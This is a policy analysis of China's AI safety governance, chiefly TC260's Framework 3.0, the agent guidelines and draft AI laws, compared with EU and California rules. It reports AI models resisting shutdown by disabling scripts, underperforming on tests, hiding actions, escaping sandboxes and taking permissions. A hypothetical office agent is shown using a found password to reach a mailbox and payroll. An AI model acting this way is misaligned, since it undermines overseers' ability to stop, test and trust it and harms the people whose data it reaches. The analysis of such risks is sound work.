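Version 3.0's most concrete passage on loss of control is an entry under inherent risks headed "behaviour departs from expectations", though the passage does not use the word 失控 ("loss of control"). TC260 writes that a model may break rules to complete a task. It may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation and get round security measures. It may even deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

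A box beside the entry gives examples from industry reports. Some models that were ordered to shut down kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or covered up what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Models trying to raise their scores also exploited flaws in a test environment, broke out of isolation and entered real systems.

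That last example fits the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents, although TC260 names no company. The example must be new in this version, since the break-in happened ten months after version 2.0 came out.

The 2024 scenario began with AI acquiring outside resources, and its later steps were self-replication, self-awareness and a bid for power. Two years later, TC260 lists acquiring outside resources as something a model may do during an ordinary task, but the entry does not mention the later steps.

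The explanation of how control is lost has changed too. The 2024 scenario involved AI that seeks power, while the 2026 entry describes a model that pursues an assigned task without respecting its limits. This is closer to how safety researchers usually reason. A system with no desire for power could still resist shutdown, because being switched off would prevent it from finishing its task. The newer explanation is also more useful to engineers, who can test whether a model obeys a stop command but cannot easily test whether it seeks power.

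According to the box, such behaviour could defeat safety constraints, let models evade human intervention and lead to the abuse of system permissions. TC260 sees new challenges in controlling and interrupting AI, and in keeping safety tests effective. Two of these challenges cast doubt on remedies in the previous version. A one-click stop is of little use if the model can disable the script behind the button, and a model that deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test may pass an evaluation it should fail.

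The damage to testing may be the more serious problem for Beijing. Sheehan and Singer argue that China's AI policy experts hope to contain the technology through technical standards and model evaluations, without burdensome new regulation. That plan depends on evaluations revealing what a model can do, and TC260 has now acknowledged that they sometimes fail to do so.

The evidence in the box is second-hand, and TC260 attributes the first two behaviours to "individual" models without saying how often they occur. Researchers often design such tests to provoke bad behaviour, so a model's refusal to shut down in a laboratory does not show that it would refuse in ordinary use. None of the cases meets the strict international definition of loss of control, but they do show that some of the abilities a system would need to escape human control already exist in partial form.

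Two other entries on inherent risks cover correcting and stopping AI, though in less dramatic terms. In one, TC260 says that the reasoning of deep learning systems is so opaque that operators may struggle to fix faults quickly or work out who is responsible. In the other, it criticises the safety mechanisms of closed models, which outsiders find hard to audit, and of open models, whose safeguards users may remove or weaken. It adds that an open model's developer cannot send a repair to every copy.

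The point about open models is awkward for China because its leading developers publish their models' weights. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, no company can shut down every copy. TC260 mentions this as a shortcoming of open models' safeguards and does not connect it to loss of control, but it directly affects whether anyone could stop a dangerous model after release.

### Agents, robots and unplanned cyberattacks

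Version 3.0 has separate headings for AI agents and for embodied AI, meaning robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. Wen calls this a structural shift in governance in an interview with the state broadcaster, published as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (CCTV News, 2026). He says that people in the internet era carried their behaviour from the physical world into a virtual one, whereas agents now act in the virtual world with consequences in the physical one.

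The agent entries describe stolen credentials, excessive permissions, misunderstood instructions, hijacked goals, poisoned tools, and corrupted memory. In many of these cases, the owner loses control of the agent to a human attacker. TC260 also lists causes of bad planning that don't require an attacker, including design flaws and changes in the operating environment. These entries don't use the word 失控, although principle 1.5 applies it to agents.

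The word 失控 ("loss of control") does appear in an entry on groups of machines, such as warehouse robots, connected vehicles and drone swarms. If one unit goes out of control (单体失控), a fault in how the machines coordinate could spread the trouble and cause a chain of accidents. This is the everyday sense of the word, as when a driver loses control of a car. The Framework uses "unexpected autonomous behaviour" for a model that disables its own shutdown script, so a search for 失控 would miss that risk.

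The entry on autonomous cyberattacks is closer to the fears in the foreign press. TC260 warns that an agent with a legitimate goal may overstep the rules, form an intention to attack without human instruction, and carry out the attack itself. In severe cases, this could cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning. In an accompanying box, TC260 adds that advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks during research and tests, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks. It attributes this to weak constraints on behaviour, poor isolation and inadequate real-time monitoring, all of which developers or operators can improve.

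TC260 lists this entry under threats to cybersecurity, after two entries about human attackers using AI and defenders falling behind. Unlike a human attacker, an unsupervised agent can't be deterred by the threat of prosecution, and the people who deployed it may not know what it is doing. These differences may matter little at first to a company whose servers are under attack, but they matter later.

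### What the risk classes imply

TC260 explains its three classes of risk by describing AI in three ways. As a product of information technology, AI has flaws, which create inherent risks. As a tool, it can be misused, which creates application risks. As a technology that imitates and extends human intelligence, it affects society, the environment, culture and ethics, which creates derivative risks. The last derivative risk TC260 lists is that AI may "even" escape human control.

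Version 2.0 of the framework introduced the class of derivative risks, which Wen associates with risks to employment and ethics. The 2024 loss-of-control scenario was placed in this class with the other ethical risks, and the extreme case is still officially classified there.

The choice matters in practice because TC260 proposes separate technical countermeasures for each class and wants to define the duties of developers, service providers and users. Repairing a flaw in a model naturally falls to its developer. Responsibility for risks from use falls largely on whoever deploys the system and decides what it can access. Derivative risks tend to be left to governments and international meetings, because no particular party is responsible for AI's effect on civilisation.

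There is a reasonable argument for treating escape from human control as a derivative risk. The extreme scenario could involve many systems from several companies and countries, and no single firm could be expected to prevent or reverse it. But such an escape would probably begin with the behaviour of a particular model, and the developer has the best chance of noticing that behaviour before release. If loss of control were treated only as a derivative risk, a company could accept that it is a grave danger and still consider others responsible for preventing it.

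Version 3.0 makes that harder because TC260 lists deception and resistance to shutdown as inherent risks, which puts early signs of loss of control among the faults that developers should deal with. This may be the most important change since 2025, although it attracted less attention than the preface or the new material on agents. However, the entry on model behaviour ends with failed safeguards and abused permissions, and TC260 does not explain how such failures might lead to the escape from human control that it mentions in its introduction to the classes.

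The space given to each class of risk also roughly indicates the drafters' priorities. The Chinese text has about six pages on application risks, three on inherent risks and two on derivative risks. Countermeasures for derivative risks take up about one page. An appendix on managing agents runs to about nine pages, while the appendix on trustworthy AI has two. Most of the practical advice in version 3.0 concerns systems that people can switch off, though length is an imperfect measure of priority, and agents need more detailed instructions because companies are already selling them.

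### How much weight the text can bear

No version of the Framework is binding. The entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* in the AGORA policy database lists the first version as "enacted" and as applying mainly to the private sector, which could make it look like a statute.

TC260 also does not estimate how likely any of its scenarios is. The grading system it introduced in 2025 is based on how intelligent an AI system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Those factors help a regulator judge how much harm a failure could do, but not whether or when AI will escape human control.

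Other Chinese institutions have been more willing to rank the danger. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work), but gave it medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. That ranking is compatible with the Framework, since TC260 never says that loss of control is more urgent than its other concerns.

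Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 of the framework, and they point out that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules. Version 3.0 covers hallucinations, badly labelled training data and emotional dependence on robots. One entry accuses unnamed countries of using export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. The framework is so broad that a reporter could support almost any account of what worries Beijing by quoting selectively.

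Official publicity has emphasised the less alarming parts of the framework. When the CAC announced version 2.0, it spoke of a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable AI development ecosystem", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The notice that Xinhua carried for version 3.0 again promised "safe and controllable" AI and did not mention loss of control. The officials and experts in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) did not mention it either, and talked about testing, sandboxes and the division of responsibility. Wang Ruomeng's silence on the subject in November was therefore consistent with earlier publicity. Chinese officials tend to present AI safety to the public as orderly management, even when the document they are presenting contains a warning about self-improving machines.

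A Chinese framework can matter without being law. Wen told CCTV News that regulators can use version 3.0 as a "ruler" to measure companies, so companies should start by meeting it themselves. He also expected firms that follow it to earn more trust from customers. The English version in China Daily is worded more cautiously, saying that regulators "may follow" the guideline. Either way, a company that needs the CAC's goodwill has a reason to read the framework closely.

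The Framework's record supports Wen's view. TC260 published a draft plan for AI safety standards in January 2025, four months after version 1.0, and by that autumn some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework with the voluntary guidance on AI risk from NIST, the American standards institute, and expect China to turn its version into binding requirements much faster. They also conclude that the Framework is written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. One of their reasons is that TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later.

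The parts of a framework that someone already knows how to test usually become standards first. Inspectors can check whether a picture carries a label, but no comparable test exists for whether AI will "always" remain under human control. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News that routine testing still fell short on contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Better tests of guardrails would help with models that ignore their limits. He did not mention tests for models that resist shutdown or hide their abilities, behaviours that TC260 had described in print three days earlier.

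## What do Chinese rules ask developers to do about loss of control?

Chinese authorities have published much advice on keeping AI systems within their limits, most of it about AI agents, but a developer who ignores it does not automatically break the law. The duties that carry penalties come mainly from cybersecurity and personal data laws, and they apply in much the same way whether a thief, a careless employee or an AI agent caused the harm.

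| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What bears on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law (amended from January 2026) and incident reporting rules | Binding | Operators must report serious network incidents, whatever the cause |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Binding | Companies must act on leaks of personal data and report them |
| Joint guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Official guidance | Developers should detect, interrupt, block and repair improper behaviour |
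| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Recommended | Grading of risks; risk management for agents |
| Guide to AI emergencies, September 2025 | Recommended | Classifying, grading and responding to AI incidents |
| Security guide for assistant agents, June 2026 | Recommended by industry | Limited permissions, isolation, human review of risky actions |
| Safety benchmark for AI models, July 2026 | Planned | Tests of generative models in six areas |
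| Comprehensive AI law | Planned | Unknown; scholars have published their own drafts |

### The May 2026 guidelines on agents

The CAC issued the agent guidelines jointly with other agencies. They cover systems that act more autonomously than an ordinary chatbot and carry out more complex tasks, according to the Reuters explainer in The Straits Times. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. The last three are familiar problems for security teams, which suggests that by loss of control the drafters meant an agent that malfunctions or oversteps rather than one that threatens humanity.

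Developers must improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour. In practice, discovery means logs and alerts that show what an agent is doing, and the other steps depend on it. A person or a monitoring program can then intervene by pausing the agent, and block it by cutting off the tool or account it is using. Recovery means restoring altered files and undoing the agent's other changes.

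Reuters uses the word "require" for this duty, but guidelines fall outside the hierarchy of laws, regulations and departmental rules that He Bo described. A regulator who wanted to fine a developer would therefore probably have to rely on another rule. A duty to "improve" is also easy to meet. Reuters mentions no deadline for stopping an agent and no minimum share of improper actions that a monitor must catch.

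Under the guidelines, users should also keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. This is hard to apply because people use agents to avoid approving every step, and someone who has to confirm fifty actions an hour will soon stop reading them. If the final say means only a right to stop the agent or reject its result, it comes too late for an irreversible action, such as sending confidential files to a stranger.

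### How the Framework grades risk

TC260's Framework 3.0 gives guidance on how much control a system needs. Appendix 1 sets out principles for grading risks, and Appendix 2 is a risk management framework for agents. The three grading criteria, listed in the main text, are where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. Companies and regulators are supposed to match their safeguards to the grade. TC260 introduced the same criteria in version 2.0 and defined five levels there, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk.

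A model that summarises minutes needs less supervision than the same model running a chemical plant, and a flaw matters more when a million people depend on the product. Regulators can also adapt the grading to their own sectors, as Sheehan and Singer noted of version 2.0. However, none of the three criteria directly measures whether people can stop the system. Two equally capable agents in the same job could receive the same grade even if one always obeys a stop command and the other occasionally ignores it.

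Industry bodies have written more detailed instructions for agents. In October 2025, China's software industry association issued a voluntary standard, *Security requirements for action of artificial intelligence agent*. In June 2026, Xinhua's website and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank where He Bo works, led the writing of a guide for assistant agents. *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (新华网 [Xinhuanet], 2026) describes the guide's five security levels, from L1 for basic protection to L5 for defences against advanced and persistent attacks.

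A higher level in the June guide means that a product better protects itself and its users, whereas a higher level in TC260's Framework means that a failure could do more harm. A careful buyer would use both scales, choosing a better-protected agent for a riskier job.

The June guide sets out safeguards for each stage of an agent's work, from receiving an instruction to cooperating with other agents. It recommends checking documents and settings and running penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Xinhua has a commercial interest in some of the advice in its article, which recommends building assistants on an authoritative body of knowledge and gives the agency's own news archive as an example.

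### An office agent borrows a password

A hypothetical case shows how these measures would work together. A trading company with 300 employees buys an agent to prepare expense reports. The agent is allowed to read one shared folder and draft emails. When a receipt is missing, the agent finds the finance manager's password in an old script in the folder, logs in to her mailbox and finds the receipt. It then uses the same password to open the payroll system and check the spelling of a name. Nobody has attacked the company, and the finished report is correct.

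Chinese researchers have documented similar behaviour in agents that put finishing a task ahead of safety or disguise misaligned actions as legitimate ones, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

The company or the developer would first grade the agent's risk. Payroll is a sensitive setting, and an agent that plans its own steps counts as more intelligent than a chatbot. But 300 employees is a small scale, so the agent might be graded at one of the lower or middle levels. If the developer sold the same agent to 20,000 companies, the grade should rise, because one flaw could cause trouble in all of them. Whoever does the grading has a reason to prefer a low grade, since it means paying for fewer safeguards.

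The June guide recommends least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. The company formally did this, since nobody gave the agent access to the mailbox, but the safeguard failed because the agent could get a working password.

A draft AI law from legal scholars at Zhejiang University deals with this more directly. 杨 (Yang, 2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, reports that the second version would require providers to isolate credentials and verify the identity of tools. It would also bar an agent from widening its own permissions by reinterpreting its task or calling other tools. This last rule fits the case closely, but it has no legal force.

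The June guide also calls for a gateway between the agent and its tools. If the gateway checked which program was making a request, and not just the password, it could refuse an agent that had the right password.

**Human intervention.** The June guide calls for human review of dangerous operations. The Zhejiang scholars would require confirmation, or limits set in advance, for actions whose consequences are serious or hard to reverse, such as transferring money, publishing information, deleting important data and controlling equipment. Their examples don't include reading somebody's email, so the agent might be able to open the mailbox without approval. Preventing that would depend on the separate ban on the agent widening its own permissions.

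The May guidelines apply once somebody notices a problem. For example, an alert might show the finance manager's account logging in from the agent's server at two in the morning. An administrator pauses the agent, then changes the password, since another program may have a copy. Recovery includes deleting any payroll data the agent saved and checking whether it put any in an email. Under the Zhejiang draft, the provider would also have to pass the stop order to any cooperating systems so that they do not continue the task.

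A user's right of final decision protects other people only if the user respects their rights. The employee who wanted an expense report was the user, and might gladly have let the agent fetch the receipt, but the account it entered belonged to the finance manager, and nobody asked her.

**Reporting.** In September 2025, TC260 issued a practice guide on classifying, grading and responding to AI security incidents. The guide does not explicitly address frontier risks, as AI Safety in China noted at the time, but it could help this company decide how seriously to take the episode. Such guides are practical advice, not binding regulation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

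The binding duties depend on how much damage an incident causes. Regulators clarified the duty to report cybersecurity incidents at about the time the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, as Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime to Address AI* describes. Under the reporting measures in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four. The thresholds depend on factors such as the money lost and the number of people whose data leaked. An incident limited to one mailbox and one look at a medium-sized company's payroll would almost certainly fall below them.

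The Personal Information Protection Law has no such high threshold. When personal data leaks or may have leaked, a company must immediately take remedial measures and notify the authorities and the people affected. It need not notify those people if its measures effectively prevent harm. It is debatable whether an agent reading the payroll counts as a leak, especially if the data never left the company.

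If the agent had used the password to read floor plans, the company might not have had to report it. The 2023 measures on generative AI would not apply, because they cover services offered to the public and leave out a company's internal tools. Wang Ruomeng's promise in November to "push" developers to report incidents voluntarily would help here, since an agent that takes a password today may do something worse after its next upgrade, and its developer needs to know.

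A court deciding liability would look for fault. The lawyer Zeng Lin told 检察日报 (Procuratorial Daily, 2026), in *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*, that responsibility for AI depends on who controls the technology, who profits from it and who can foresee the harm. Zeng also said courts can use the 2023 measures on generative AI as a guide to a provider's duty of care. That remark was about copyright, but a judge could plausibly use the agent guidelines in a similar way, which would give them some indirect force.

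In the office case, the developer designed the agent and the company left a password in a shared folder. Both could have foreseen trouble, and the developer would struggle to claim otherwise because TC260 had published a warning about agents that obtain permissions on their own. The Zhejiang scholars would divide liability according to each party's fault, control and contribution to the damage. They would also require whoever dealt directly with the customer to accept the complaint, even if the fault lay in someone else's model.

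All this assumes that the agent stops when the administrator pauses it. But the agent could disable the pause function or copy the password to a rented server in order to finish its report. People would still need the four abilities in the May guidelines, but the agent would have interfered with at least two of them. The company would need a control that the agent cannot reach, such as cutting the power or blocking the network from another machine, and even that would not stop a copy of the agent running elsewhere. The published summaries of the guidelines and the June guide contain no test for this situation.

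### Who tests the models?

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is funding a different kind of test for AI models. In July 2026 an institute under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark, which is a standard set of tests. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six areas: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The plan covers 31 risks in five categories, and the testers will combine automated attacks with human oversight.

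Loss of control is not one of the six areas. "Value alignment" could be read to cover a model that disobeys instructions, but the problems Chen mentions are hallucinations, data leaks and "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get around a model's safety limits. The office agent misbehaved without anyone prompting it to, while trying to be helpful, and a test built around hostile questions could easily miss that.

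CAICT, which the ministry also oversees, knows about the problem. It lists "alignment resistance" among the frontier risks in a report on AI safety, according to a summary by AI Safety in China. The benchmark was at the recruitment stage in July, so its builders could still add tests for resistance to shutdown. But CAICT ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, which makes this less likely.

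China already requires some pre-release testing. Under the 2023 measures, companies must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. These checks focus on a chatbot's output. They can keep a product off the market, which shows that Beijing is willing to make developers wait for approval if it considers a risk serious enough.

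For other risks, the system would combine companies' own assessments, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told CCTV News. He also said testers should keep adjusting their methods as the technology changes. Regular retesting would matter particularly for agents, because a new tool or a larger memory can change what an agent does even when the underlying model stays the same.

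Third-party assessment is mostly optional. Chinese standards allow developers to commission an assessment, according to Reuters, and envisage outside evaluators and security researchers testing and auditing open models. Developers that commission an assessment usually choose the assessor. Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated. Open-weight models have the advantage that outside researchers can examine them without permission, but only after release, when the developer can no longer take them back.

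### What could a comprehensive law add?

In late 2025, *AI Safety in China* described the amended Cybersecurity Law as part of a strategy of adding AI clauses to existing laws instead of passing a separate one. The amendment created no new binding obligations for AI developers. The NDRC has since promised a separate law, and the office case suggests what it could usefully contain. Legislators could require companies to report an AI system that exceeds its authority, even when no personal data leaks. They could also give a named regulator the power to suspend a model, and penalise developers that release one without testing whether people can interrupt it.

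Legal scholars have been drafting possible versions of an AI law for several years. The earliest prominent one, a 2023 model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is among the most demanding on powerful models. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* explains that Article 43 would require providers of foundation models, which serve many different purposes, to have an independent body made up mostly of outsiders report on them each year. Articles 25 and 50 call for human control of AI through oversight and technical means, including when it operates autonomously.

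A yearly report would give outsiders a regular look at a developer's work, but a company can release several models in a year, and a model could cause harm long before the next report.

Article 9 of another scholars' draft, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is titled "Principle of Human Intervention". It calls for developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks, and to set up human supervision and audit mechanisms. These mechanisms can reveal that something has gone wrong, but despite its title, the article does not expressly require developers to build systems that a human can interrupt.

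Scholars at Nanjing University proposed a much shorter law in April 2026. AI Safety in China describes it as a "basic law" of general principles that would leave the details to later regulations. The proposal may be the best guide to the NDRC's plans, since Wang also spoke of "basic" legislation and of the beams and pillars of AI law. If the legislature takes that route, the law would settle little about loss of control, and developers would have to wait for the regulations to learn what to test.

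Zhejiang University's draft AI law is the most detailed of the recent proposals. Version 1.0, launched on 24 September 2026, has 99 articles, down from 174. The draft's central idea is that a system's abilities, reliability and task should fit one another. 红星新闻 (Red Star News, 2026), in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布*, interviewed Sun Xiaoxia, a law professor who leads the university's digital law institute, about how this would work.

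The scholars would rate each system on three scales:

- Its ability to act has four levels, from helping with a task to carrying it out autonomously. Assessors would consider the tools it may use, how long it can run without a break and how far it can change its surroundings.
- Its "cognitive maturity" also has four levels. This covers accuracy, but also whether people can take over, whether the system stays within its limits and whether they can trace what it did.
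- The effect of the task is low, general or high. Tasks that affect life and health, personal freedom or public safety would count as high.

The office agent would rate high for ability, because it can carry out several steps across several programs, but low for staying within its limits. The scholars would call this a mismatch and could tell the company to give the agent a simpler job. Their approach considers whether people can take control, which TC260's three criteria do not directly address. The approach would also cover a fairly weak model in a dangerous role, such as one that adjusts a patient's ventilator.

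It suits frontier models less well. Sun argues that AI risk comes from a poor fit between a machine's abilities, its reliability and its task, rather than from how powerful it is. But a developer testing a new model may not have chosen a task for it yet. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an evaluation, and a company could have described their task as a harmless exercise. Safety researchers who favour capability thresholds would say that a model with strong hacking skills needs strict containment before anyone decides what it is for.

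Sun's scheme covers a system from research and testing through to withdrawal, and assessors would reassess it whenever the system or its task changed. The four levels of ability are a kind of capability threshold, though the scholars base them on what a system may do in use, not on the computing power used to train it. Sun concedes that the scholars still have to work out how to test cognitive maturity and how large a mismatch must be before it counts. Neither Sun's interview nor Yang's report mentions a duty to shut down a frontier model.

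The drafters also visited more than 20 AI and internet firms, and scholars told Caixin that version 1.0 responds to complaints about duplicated compliance, too many procedures before launch and the burden on small businesses. Mandatory pre-release testing is the sort of procedure these firms want less of. A threshold covering only the largest developers could spare small companies, but the published accounts do not describe one.

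Version 2.0, released on 7 November, four days after the NDRC's briefing, concentrates on agents. Besides the rules on permissions, it would let users pause a task or withdraw authorisation partway through. Companies would have to keep the records needed to investigate serious incidents, and would normally have 15 working days to answer a user's request for them. If legislators adopted these clauses, much of the advice in the May guidelines would become enforceable duties. The clauses deal with shopping, payments and data far more than with AI that escapes human control.

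Local legislatures may act before the national one. *AI立法地方探路*, in the state magazine 瞭望 (Liaowang, 2026), presents local AI laws as a way to explore more forward-looking safety regulation, and the Zhejiang team worked on two draft regulations for Hangzhou alongside its own proposal. City rules can show which duties companies can meet, but they are poorly suited to regulating a model that anyone in China can download.

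Prosecutors also want to be involved. In China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026), Liu Taizong of the Supreme People's Procuratorate promised to help advance an AI law. The problems he cited were opaque algorithms, poisoned data, hallucinations and criminals' use of deepfakes. These overlap a good deal with the harms Wang had listed the day before, a further hint that the law will start with misuse and everyday failures.

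### Duties in the European Union and California

The European Union and California already have binding rules for the most powerful models. The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and California's SB 53 covers frontier developers, with the heaviest duties for those that earn more than $500 million a year. ChinaTechNews' *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026) reports that Illinois and New York have also passed laws that make top developers disclose how they test for catastrophic risks.

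| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Presumed above 10²⁵ calculations in training | Above 10²⁶ calculations in training | None based on a model's capability |
| Before release | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Compulsory assessment for some public services, mainly on content |
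| Reporting | Serious incidents; between 2 and 15 days under the Code of Practice | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Serious network incidents within 1 to 4 hours; no separate duty for loss of control |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None specific to loss of control |

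On 2 August 2026, European regulators gained the power to enforce these duties, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which names loss of control as one of four risks they must always assess. If a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems, the developer has five days to report it.

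The evaluator METR has published a sample safety policy to show what the European code and California's law mean for a developer. The November 2025 version marks which parts come from each and sets out a process for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. No published Chinese measure sets out a comparable process for loss of control, with a level of risk at which the developer must stop. TC260's five grades could serve as a starting point if a regulator attached consequences to the top ones.

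California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. TC260 describes much the same behaviour in Framework 3.0, but Chinese developers, unlike Californian ones, do not have to report it.

California's law would not cover the office agent, because stealing a password falls far short of a catastrophe, and the European duties for systemic risk would probably not apply either. China's advice on agents is more useful to the company because it covers passwords, permissions and ordinary mistakes. Chinese rules offer much less guidance to a developer whose new model tries to copy itself out of the laboratory, and the developer might have no legal duty to tell anyone.

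## What do Chinese leaders mean by keeping AI under human control?

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping said AI must always remain under human control. Officials and companies look to such speeches for guidance when written rules are vague, so what he meant affects what they do.

Chinese leaders' calls to keep AI under human control have two main readings. On the escape reading, the leaders fear that AI systems will stop obeying anyone. On the security reading, they fear that hostile governments, criminals or careless users will turn AI against Communist Party rule, public order or national defence. A model that always obeys its owner poses no problem on the escape reading, but on the security reading it may be a serious threat if the owner is a foreign spy agency.

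Most of the leaders' statements up to 2025 fit the security reading better. The Shanghai speech supports the escape reading more strongly, though several passages fit either reading.

### "Safe, reliable and controllable", 2018 to 2025

In October 2018, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". In the same sentence he called for protecting the people's interests and national security. *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (People's Daily, 2026) still quoted the remark in June 2026 and called AI a key variable in national security. Both tie controllable AI to security. The Chinese term for "controllable", 可控, can also mean free of foreign dependence.

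The phrase about human control is newer, but China used it before Shanghai, in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the official English text on the CAC's website, warns of "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" and says that governing AI "bears on the future of humanity". It later asks developers to make AI more explainable and predictable, and to ensure that it always stays under human control.

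That clause supports a modest version of the escape reading, because it gives the job to the people who build AI and links control to whether they can understand and predict a model's behaviour. In the more political parts of the initiative, China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's internal affairs and social system, and calls for joint action against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals. The initiative covers both kinds of danger, but it uses the words "human control" for the engineering one.

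In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for an oversight system for AI safety, in one clause of a long decision on economic and political reform. The clause is in the part on national security, in a paragraph that also covers disaster response, food and drug safety, biosecurity and cybersecurity. This suggests that the Party saw AI as a public hazard for the state to manage, like an epidemic or a contaminated medicine. Such hazards could include an AI system that escapes human control, but nothing in the clause shows that the drafters were thinking of one.

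Xi returned to the subject at a Politburo study session on 25 April 2025. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), he wanted China to mobilise resources nationwide, rely on its own technology and put applications first. He also asked for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable", a phrase from 2018. The Shanghai speech repeated most of this list.

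Zhang Xin's commentary on the session for the news site Huanqiu, *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*, combines the two fears. Zhang quoted Xi's remark that AI brings unprecedented opportunities and risks, and listed technology going out of control last among the risks, after others such as biased algorithms and job losses. Zhang wrote that all of them could disrupt the economy and society and might even threaten national security, and blamed Western technology blockades for adding to the danger.

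The public sees only summaries of Politburo sessions, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the Shanghai speech. Xi may therefore have said more about AI escaping control in 2025 than the record shows. Arcesati reports that he did warn of loss of control at a January 2026 study session on future technologies in general.

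### What Xi said in Shanghai

Control was the second of four main points in Xi's speech, after openness and growth and before cultural diversity and global governance. In *Full text*, the official English version, Xi (2026) calls AI "a trusted tool for humanity" and asks governments to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He wants laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and ensure that AI is "always under human control".

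In the next sentence he objected to "overstretching the national security concept" and to countries that put their own security above that of others. Chinese officials often make this complaint about American export controls. The line about human control comes between a warning about misuse and a grievance about foreign policy, which fits the security reading.

Xi's wording slightly favors the other reading, in which human control means more than stopping people from misusing AI. He listed preventing abuse and keeping AI under human control as separate aims, which would be redundant if they meant the same thing. This is not decisive, because Chinese official speeches often repeat points.

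The strongest evidence for the escape reading is the line near the end about forestalling loss of control (失控). The Chinese is more pointed than the English in the bilingual version from Yunnan's foreign affairs office (2026). In the Chinese, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. Because he links the danger to the pace of technical progress, this sounds more like a fear of what future systems will be able to do than a fear of, say, political rumours, which people could already mass-produce with older models.

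But Xi did not say who or what might lose control. The preceding clause is about getting the degree of regulation right, so he could also have meant a government falling behind a fast-moving industry. Arcesati calls the remark Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, and thinks it probably refers to AI systems misbehaving.

Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) does not make clear which danger he meant. Arcesati suggests that the distinction could show concern about safety flaws in the design of models, which would count as inherent risks. But TC260's Framework has entries on AI escaping or resisting control under both inherent and secondary risks (the latter also translated as "derivative").

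### The four "questions of the times"

TC260 almost certainly took the four "questions of the times" in the preface to Framework 3.0 from this speech, which Xi gave two months earlier. Early on, he said that humanity had to face them:

- When machines begin to think, how should people get along with them?
- When algorithms take part in decisions, how can safety be guaranteed?
- When technology challenges ethics, how can governance keep up?
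- When the divide keeps widening, how can everyone benefit?

Only the question about thinking machines comes close to the escape reading. But Xi asked how to live with the machines, not how to restrain them. Arcesati connects this question to the leadership's vision of people collaborating with machine intelligence, developed over a decade. The question about algorithms could support either reading, since 安全 means both safety and security. The other two questions are about society and about inequality between countries.

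The questions spread easily as slogans. In August, the state-run newspaper Global Times opened *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) with all four and then turned to Xi's hopes for human well-being. The presence of the questions in the Framework's preface mainly shows that its drafters were following Xi's latest speech, as drafters of Chinese policy documents usually do, and is not independent evidence of alarm.

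### How official writers explained "human control"

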